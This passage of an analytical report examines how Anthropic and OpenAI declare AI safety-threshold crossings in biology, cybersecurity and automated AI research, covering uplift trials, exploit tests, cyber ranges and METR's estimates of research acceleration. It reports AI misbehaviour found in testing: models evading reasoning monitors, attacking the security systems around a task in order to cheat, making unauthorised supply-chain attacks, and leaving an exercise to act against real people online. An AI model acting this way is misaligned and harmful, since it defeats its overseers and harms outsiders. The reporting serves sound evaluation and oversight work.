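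These limits apply only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all three, and a model might help more or less with those steps than with the tasks in the trial. An attacker might also be better at using models, or have more than eight weeks. Claude models accounted for only about a quarter of the text that participants generated, so the trial did not test Opus 4 in particular, and Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models available. They advise against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, which the AI companies run, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design.

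Whether the designated models had the capability depends on how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", and neither company's definition gives a number. The models of mid-2025 probably did not provide a several-fold increase in what novices can accomplish in the laboratory, but they may have provided an increase of 40%. Anthropic and OpenAI had said only that they could not rule the capability out, and the trial's results are consistent with that.

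It does suggest caution about expert opinion, on which both companies relied. Before the results were known, subject specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, but the group with models by much more. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did.

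### Why trials trail the models

The laboratory trial began about a month after Opus 4 was released. Partway through, participants received two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of this delay is hard to avoid. Participants need weeks to learn laboratory skills, and researchers then need time to analyse the results and get advice on whether it is safe to publish them. Low success rates add to the delay because they mean a trial needs more participants. Researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from 6.6%.

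The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If novices had done far better with mid-2025 models, outsiders could reasonably have assumed that stronger models would help at least as much. A finding of little or no benefit is a much poorer guide to later models, because the next model may correct the mistakes that held people back. A developer releasing a new model in a few weeks therefore cannot rely on a reassuring trial of an old one and has to use quick tests and judgment instead.

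### From "treated as" to "judged"

In September 2026 Anthropic went further than it had with Opus 4. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, it wrote, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and said it held its view "with some uncertainty". By then Anthropic's most capable model came in two versions, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the later pair as the same model with different safeguards.

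This is a stronger statement than a precautionary designation because Anthropic was giving its opinion of what the model could do. But the card's summary cites no experiment in which novices succeeded, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had become more confident. The judgment doesn't show that the 2025 designation was right, because it concerned a much later model.

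Three weeks later the wording changed back. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It also reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its biology and chemistry tests. Anthropic may have been a little less sure about Opus 5.5, or whoever drafted the summary may have seen no difference between the verbs. Either way, an outsider who recorded a demonstrated crossing on 1 September and a precautionary designation on 22 September would have recorded a change in wording with little change in the evidence.

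### Why Mythos 5.2 stayed below CB-2

Under the wording Anthropic adopted in the summer of 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, August 2026), a model crosses CB-2 only if it can stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. To test this, Anthropic asks teams of experts to work on hard research problems with the model's help, and has graders assess their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November 2026 system card.

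The exercise used two scenarios as harmless stand-ins for weapons work, one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for the reports produced with Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, and 13 of the 16 people in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished in that time without the model.

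If the graders are right, the model saved a great deal of time, and the saving had grown quickly, since Anthropic had published the Opus 5.5 results less than two months earlier. But no report in any round of the exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in which the model cited only superficially relevant research and overestimated how new a minor variation was. The model was very good at literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at telling which ideas were original and which technical details mattered.

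Those failures matter for the threshold. A team with money and recent PhDs can already read papers and run analyses, if slowly, but it would need a rare specialist to judge which of its ideas might work. Mythos 5.2 was unreliable at that judgment. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several weaknesses that the company thought disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2.

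The time savings are also less certain than they appear, because graders estimated them instead of measuring them against teams that worked without the model. Participants said they could not have managed alone, but impressions of this kind proved unstable in the laboratory trial. However, the teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the software around the model, so a determined group with better tools might get more out of it.

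Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would count as reaching it. Without that score, nobody outside the company can tell whether a rise from 8.4 to 15 days covers most of the distance to the threshold or a small part of it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance, since each model looks like a modest improvement on the last and somebody may one day find a way around the failures that limit the models.

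The objection is a good one, though a published threshold score would not settle everything. Anthropic published one for the Opus 4 experiment and applied the stronger safeguards even though the model scored below it. The score still let outsiders see that Anthropic had been more cautious than its own threshold required, which they could not check for Mythos 5.2. In the meantime, the feasibility rating is the most useful figure to compare across system cards. It is closer to the capability CB-2 describes than working days saved, and faster literature searches alone would be unlikely to raise a report's rating far above 3.

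## Cybersecurity: a designation based on positive evidence

A developer can test whether a model can break into well-protected software by giving it a copy in an isolated laboratory and seeing whether its attack works. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra, and in September 2026 they led to its first Critical designation, probably the clearest demonstrated crossing of a safety threshold so far.

### From suspicion to finding

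OpenAI published very little evidence before its 1 September finding. Its precautionary notice of 7 August cited expert views and internal tests from the previous few days, but didn't name the tests or give scores. On 18 August, OpenAI cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

A model can meet the threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's plain-language summary of its finding and most of its evidence correspond to the first.

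OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes the most important tests. Staff experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

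Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, using several previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. With the kernel, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

The benchmark results are weaker evidence, partly for reasons that OpenAI gives. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into exploits (working means of breaking in). In one task, it failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen many of the flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on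 that set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, since ExploitBench gives full marks for one success in five attempts. Astra still did much better on the new set than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws outside the set.

OpenAI also tested both models on 22 challenges based on the kinds of software found in its own internal systems. All but one of the flaws involved were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

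OpenAI did not publish a score that would count as Critical for any of these tests. It had set passing scores for the High threshold, which GPT-5.3-Codex met, but it has since retired two of the High tests as too easy. OpenAI's staff therefore reached the Critical finding by judging the evidence as a whole. The attacks on the browser and the kernel must have strongly influenced that judgment, because they come closest to what the Critical threshold describes.

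### How well the evidence fits the wording

The word "many" is the hardest to satisfy, because OpenAI's experts reported on only two hardened targets, though both are widely used and can reasonably be called critical. "Without human intervention" is nearly satisfied. The experts gave Astra a second instruction when the first browser turned out to be under-protected, but they did not tell it how to proceed. OpenAI summarised the finding as an ability to work "without a person guiding each step", which is an easier standard than the framework's.

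Irregular, the security lab that had earlier tested GPT-5.3-Codex, widened the range of targets. The main test in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a set of 226 challenges on current software and devices, with no planted flaws, which Irregular had sorted by expected difficulty. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
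| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device, among other products. This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim of a large jump. But Irregular also reported that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", and the threshold concerns hardened targets. In the browser test, for example, Irregular had switched off the barrier that normally contains such a break-in.

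The two sets of results can both be right. OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day with dozens of helpers, and Irregular may have given it less time or help. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". The Elite results are not strong evidence of a limit on Astra's ability. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each Elite challenge would fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Irregular's difficulty ratings were also rough predictions, as both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones.

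A strict reader could say that OpenAI has shown the capability in several systems but not yet in many. This doubt is much narrower than the one about the 2025 biology designations, which were made when nobody had shown that a model could enable a novice to complete the task.

### What OpenAI had to do before release

Critical safeguards also apply during development, so after the August notice, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more isolated environments, strengthened the encryption of its weights and monitored everything the model did as an agent. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

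A better-known pause followed a security breach in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened security. It held back one large run until 28 August. The two-week pause came before the Critical finding, so an outsider would be wrong to read it as a consequence of that finding. When OpenAI announced the finding on 1 September, it said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. The finding therefore did not trigger the halt that the framework prescribes when a Critical model lacks specified safeguards.

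OpenAI planned for the risks that people would misuse Astra after release and that Astra would do harm on its own initiative. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to trick models into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model are meant to catch much of what Astra doesn't refuse. Four private firms looked for ways around the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some, which the company says it has addressed.

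A small group of testers got the most advanced hacking functions first, with a programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw with ordinary access, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. The designation therefore describes capabilities that most of Astra's users cannot reach unless they defeat the safeguards, so a forecast of harm from Astra has to include an estimate of how often people will defeat them.

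OpenAI relies on Astra's training to guard against the second danger, along with a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and its actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs while the model is working, so harm can happen before the monitor stops the task. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping incriminating material out of its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to try.

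The evidence conflicts on whether Astra would misbehave unprompted. OpenAI set up very hard tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in its simulations, Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Outside testing therefore supported OpenAI's claims about Astra's restraint less than its claims about Astra's ability.

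### GPT-6.2 and the hardest outside test

OpenAI next designated models as Critical on 17 November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gave that label to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's label told readers little new, because its predecessor was already Critical and the framework has no higher level. Sol's was more informative. In September, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Sol as a lower-cost alternative to Astra and had treated it as High. Eight weeks later, the next Sol was Critical. If the capability is spreading to cheaper models that quickly, the number of people who could misuse it may grow faster than the list of Critical models suggests.

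The safeguards had not improved at the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in both models and that it had adjusted their refusals of high-risk requests in response. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had no evident plan to fix this, but he accepted that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

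The most demanding outside test came two weeks after the card. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network, or cyber range, that the institute designed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. Designers of earlier ranges usually planted a route for the attacker to find. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute put Zero Energy through a security review and left no intended way in.

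GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9 reported in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

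This bears on the second way of meeting the Critical threshold, about which OpenAI had published less. Each model had to find its own route through a reasonably secure network and follow it to the end without help. OpenAI had rated the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High and both newer ones Critical, and the contrast in their results is also what one would expect if the company had drawn the line between the two levels in a sensible place.

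The result is not a reliable forecast of real attacks. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 notes. The lack of defenders may matter most, because in Irregular's tests Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol almost everywhere except in evasion, where it scored 52% to the older model's 51%. If evasion there means avoiding detection, Astra was no better than the older model at going unnoticed, despite being much better at breaking in.

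Zero Energy also cannot measure how much more capable GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra, because both models solved it every time they could. The NCSC still treated the results as a reason for every organisation to act, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

### Anthropic's warning without a threshold

On 7 April 2026, four months before OpenAI's first notice about Astra, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, largely because of its cybersecurity capabilities. This was a strong warning about hacking, but a list of announced threshold crossings would have omitted it because Anthropic's framework has no cybersecurity threshold.

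Outside tests supported the warning. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from earlier ones. It was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend.

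The same tests suggest that Mythos Preview did not stay far ahead of its competitors for long. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish The Last Ones. It and Mythos Preview each finished in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be due to chance.

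Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model, so GPT-5.5 cannot have been above High. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model had no cybersecurity designation but came with tight restrictions on who could use it. A ranking by formal level would have put Anthropic's model below GPT-5.5, and a ranking by restrictions might have put it above, although the two had similar results in AISI's tests.

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy group, made a related complaint about Astra. It praised OpenAI for disclosing so much, but objected that OpenAI both defines the Critical threshold and assesses whether a model has crossed it, and that outsiders cannot tell how Critical corresponds to another company's levels. The institute wants a public registry of which models have crossed significant thresholds and on what evidence. A registry would help with the evidence, but it would still have omitted Mythos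 Preview if it recorded only crossings of thresholds that companies had chosen to define. Common tests avoid that problem, and AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

Testing of Mythos 5, a later model, produced another warning sign that no designation captured. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of the runs agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters disabled. These are counts from a single challenge, not rates, so they do not show that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times as likely to do this. But for someone worried about models acting without permission, they may be more useful than a cybersecurity level, which measures a model's capabilities rather than how it tends to behave.

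### What separates Astra's case from a precautionary one

In Astra's system card, OpenAI determined that the model "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity, a designation based on demonstrated capability. In biology, OpenAI is "treating" Astra as High as a precaution, and it adds that laboratory studies of uplift may yet change that conclusion. Later studies could also change the estimate of how widely Astra's cybersecurity ability extends, but they could not show that it was unable to write the attacks it has already written.

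The biology designation rests mainly on four sets of questions. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative score on three, and OpenAI thinks two of those may now be too easy to be useful. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI could point to working exploits and send reports to the makers of the affected software, who can check them. Other outsiders can't do so yet because OpenAI is withholding the product names while systems may still be unpatched.

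Outside testers studied both areas. SecureBio recorded its highest score yet on one virology test and a small decline on another, but neither test involved a novice attempting a task. Irregular found new flaws in real products, and AISI watched Astra take over a network. Neither group repeated OpenAI's browser or kernel experiment, so they replicated its findings only in a loose sense, but a mistake in OpenAI's set-up could not have carried over into their work. Both depended on OpenAI for access to the model with its safeguards off, and Irregular worked in partnership with the company.

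The cybersecurity designation also required more changes from OpenAI than the biology one. OpenAI already had High biology safeguards in place for earlier models, so keeping them for Astra took little new work. For cybersecurity, it had to restrict Astra's most advanced functions and run monitoring that it says uses significant computing power. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also hinder agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

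However, the delay was modest, at just under four weeks between the first notice and the release, and the Hugging Face break-in accounts for some of the disruption to Astra's development. The model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay of that length is some evidence that OpenAI believed its own finding, but it is much weaker evidence about the capability than the exploits are.

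## Thresholds rewritten, and crossings not declared

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra by its threshold wording from April 2025, so outsiders could check the Critical finding against a definition that was more than a year old. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its policy at least three times between May 2025 and July 2026 in ways that affect what a threshold or a safeguard level means. The dispute over whether AI now speeds up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold depends heavily on the latest wording.

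### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, it had introduced a version of its policy that no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. This reduced the security Anthropic had to provide without changing the capabilities that triggered ASL-3. The company stated the exclusion in its account of the activation, but someone relying on an older copy of the policy would still have expected protection against theft by those employees.

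The 2025 policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was two years of progress in the field, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, within a single year. In February 2026, while assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that the entry-level threshold was becoming harder to rule out. Later that month, it dropped that threshold and kept the idea of compressing two years of progress into one.

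The February revision also ended the numbered levels beyond ASL-3. Under the 2025 policy, a model that crossed the higher research threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic also expected to apply ASL-4 to models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic had not yet written a full ASL-4 standard, and the new policy did not include one.

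In July 2026 Anthropic reworded the research threshold again, along with CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It disclosed both changes in the opening chapter of its August risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the new research wording harder to parse but acceptable. He was more worried about CB-2, because Anthropic had narrowed it to cover only models that substitute for scarce experts. A model that helped a weapons team in some other way might now stay below the threshold.

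The new research wording makes a crossing harder to declare through its conditions about further acceleration and the best past pace. But it also makes one easier to declare in other ways, because Anthropic needs only a plausible case that automation caused much of the doubling, and the doubling can be either observed or expected. The progress required may also be smaller. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of growth at that rate would be roughly 1,000-fold. In its July example, a doubled pace means growth of only 81-fold.

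Suppose a foundation decided in early 2025 to change its grants when Anthropic reached ASL-4. Each revision affected that plan differently.

| Change | Effect on a plan to "act at ASL-4" |
|---|---|
| Narrower ASL-3 security, May 2025 | The trigger stays the same, but models just below it have less protection than the foundation may have assumed. |
| No entry-level threshold, February 2026 | The foundation loses a warning that would probably have come before ASL-4. |
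| No numbered levels above ASL-3, February 2026 | The trigger can no longer occur. |
| New research and CB-2 wording, July 2026 | If the foundation had switched to these thresholds in February, its trigger has changed again. |

The foundation might not notice that its plan had stopped working. No ASL-4 announcement would come, and its staff could take that as good news. A plan that described the worrying ability itself, such as AI doubling the pace of research at a leading developer, would still have applied after every revision, though somebody would have had to measure the pace.

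### When a revision is fair

Anthropic had good reasons to replace the entry-level test. A model that cannot do any employee's whole job may still speed up everyone who uses it. The company could then be making much faster progress while truthfully reporting that it had not automated any employee's job.

METR (2026) raised this problem in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR objected that AI might substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe. It thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that made calibrated answers unlikely. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer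 as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own later tests supported that conclusion and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in a key field.

A threshold about the pace of progress is better than one about replacing junior staff. Mowshowitz makes a more general case for allowing revisions, because a company that could never loosen a rule would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening, particularly when a model is about to cross the threshold. An if-then commitment is meant to decide the response before anyone has a release to rush out. He therefore wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, and to accept some real disadvantages from doing so.

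The timing of Anthropic's changes gives this objection some force. The company narrowed its security standard days before it had to meet it, and retired the entry-level threshold within weeks of finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. This could be innocent, because people read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, and so find its faults then. The timing alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic changed the rules because they were faulty or because they were inconvenient.

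Anthropic could have made the revisions much easier for outsiders to interpret by giving two verdicts for a while, one under the old wording and one under the new. Readers could then have seen whether a model stayed below the threshold only because the wording had changed. Without both verdicts, Mowshowitz has come to take Anthropic's thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects the company to find a way around a technical crossing that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the definition does not cover it. If he is right, Anthropic's conduct may be sensible in both cases, but outsiders cannot use the formal verdict as a measurement.

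### The public and private August reports

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the situation as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was also using a model internally, called Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and did not plan to release.

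Model 2's advance looks large on one measurement in the report and small on another. Mowshowitz notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's general index of capability, though, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he estimates is about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal research without giving it a full range of other skills. If so, a general index would understate how much the model could speed up development of the next one.

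Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR also read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator that Anthropic tracks. In METR's view, the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

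The public wording accurately describes Anthropic's best guess. The company had a reason to think the true figure was lower than 1.97, which came from a single indicator. But a reader of "not yet" would naturally conclude that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, when it thought one was plausible. If Anthropic had applied the burden of proof that led to the ASL-3 activation to automated research in August 2026, the doubt in the private report would probably have been enough for a precautionary designation.

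METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A company can double its pace of research while its current models are still too weak, or too closely monitored, to cause a catastrophe. The doubling matters because it shortens the time before stronger models arrive.

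### How METR measured the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, separately estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR had seen internal data and interviewed staff, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

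The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted one trend to scores before October 2025 and another to scores since, and found that the later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

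The estimate depends a good deal on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and that including newer internal models raised it to 1.9. With only the public models, a reader could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is much harder to defend with the internal models included.

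Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. The first would be a reason to lower the 1.9 estimate, while the second would leave it roughly intact.

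The benchmarks in an index also affect the result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to tasks that models carry out as agents, while Epoch's gives more weight to high-end mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's because he thinks agentic coding matters more for AI that speeds up AI research. That choice is reasonable for this purpose, but it means that 1.9 describes an area in which AI progress may be unusually fast, rather than AI progress in general.

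The measured speed-up also depends on the date chosen as the end of the old trend. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it tried different dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it, a speed-up of about 1.9 times. With the break at the next Opus model, the figures were 15.7 and 67.4, a speed-up of 4.3 times. The second calculation had only about two months of data after the break, so one exceptional model could dominate the result. METR had more months and more models, but it still warned that Anthropic had gone through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and even an ordinary recovery looks like an acceleration when compared with a slow period.

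News coverage left much of this out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's comparison was with a nineteen-month period and covered only tasks with clear right answers.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could also be moving faster because it has hired more people or bought more computers. METR confidently ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with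 one another.

If the old pace is 1, the pace in October 2026 was 1.9, an increase of 0.9. AI's share of that increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On these figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

This does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because "double" can mean at least three things. On the most generous reading, the whole pace counts, which is 1.9 times the old pace, as long as AI is a plausible cause of much of the difference. On a stricter reading, only AI's contribution to the increase counts, which gives 1.7. On the strictest, the comparison is between the present pace and what Anthropic would now be achieving without AI. Other factors contributed 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18, and 1.9 ÷ 1.18 is about 1.6.

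METR's confidence interval roughly shows how much the choice matters. The chances below assume that 1.9 is the middle estimate, that the uncertainty above it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that AI's share is fixed at 80%. They leave out doubts about the index and the models included, so they are illustrations, not forecasts.

| What has to reach 2 | Estimate | Overall pace needed | Rough chance |
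|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace ÷ old pace | 1.9 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Old pace plus AI's contribution | 1.7 | 2.25 | 20% |
| Present pace ÷ present pace without AI | 1.6 | 2.67 | 4% |

From the same data, then, an outsider could conclude that a crossing is nearly as likely as not, or that it is quite unlikely. Anthropic's July wording partly supports more than one reading. It requires double the rate the company would expect without significant AI help, which seems to match the last row. But if Anthropic estimates that rate from its own past, the first row applies. The definition also requires double the fastest such rate over at least three model generations, and METR's baseline may have been slower than that.

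Some corrections would make a crossing more likely. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so AI contributed to the old pace too. If AI had supplied a tenth of that pace, the present pace without AI would be 1.08 instead of 1.18, and the ratio in the last row would rise from 1.6 to about 1.8. METR also based its overall judgment of "around twice" partly on redacted evidence, which may be stronger than the index.

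### Why faster researchers are not enough

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times on average, far more than twofold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measure how much faster employees feel they work, which is connected to the pace at which models improve but isn't the same thing.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much this would raise a researcher's output if the code were as good and as concise as before. The increase is well below eightfold because coding is only part of the job, but coding agents alone more than doubled output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI-written code may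 well be longer than it needs to be, in which case the true effect is smaller.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling researchers' productivity does not double the pace of progress. Cotra is at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the redacted parts. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. If computing power still only triples, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach the 81-fold growth in Anthropic's example, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

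Better algorithms require experiments as well as ideas, and AI help does not increase the computing power available for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally. In economists' simple model for such cases, progress then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much effective labour. The full range is four to nine times. Researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace as they use up the easier discoveries, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI must by now be multiplying their effective labour about tenfold.

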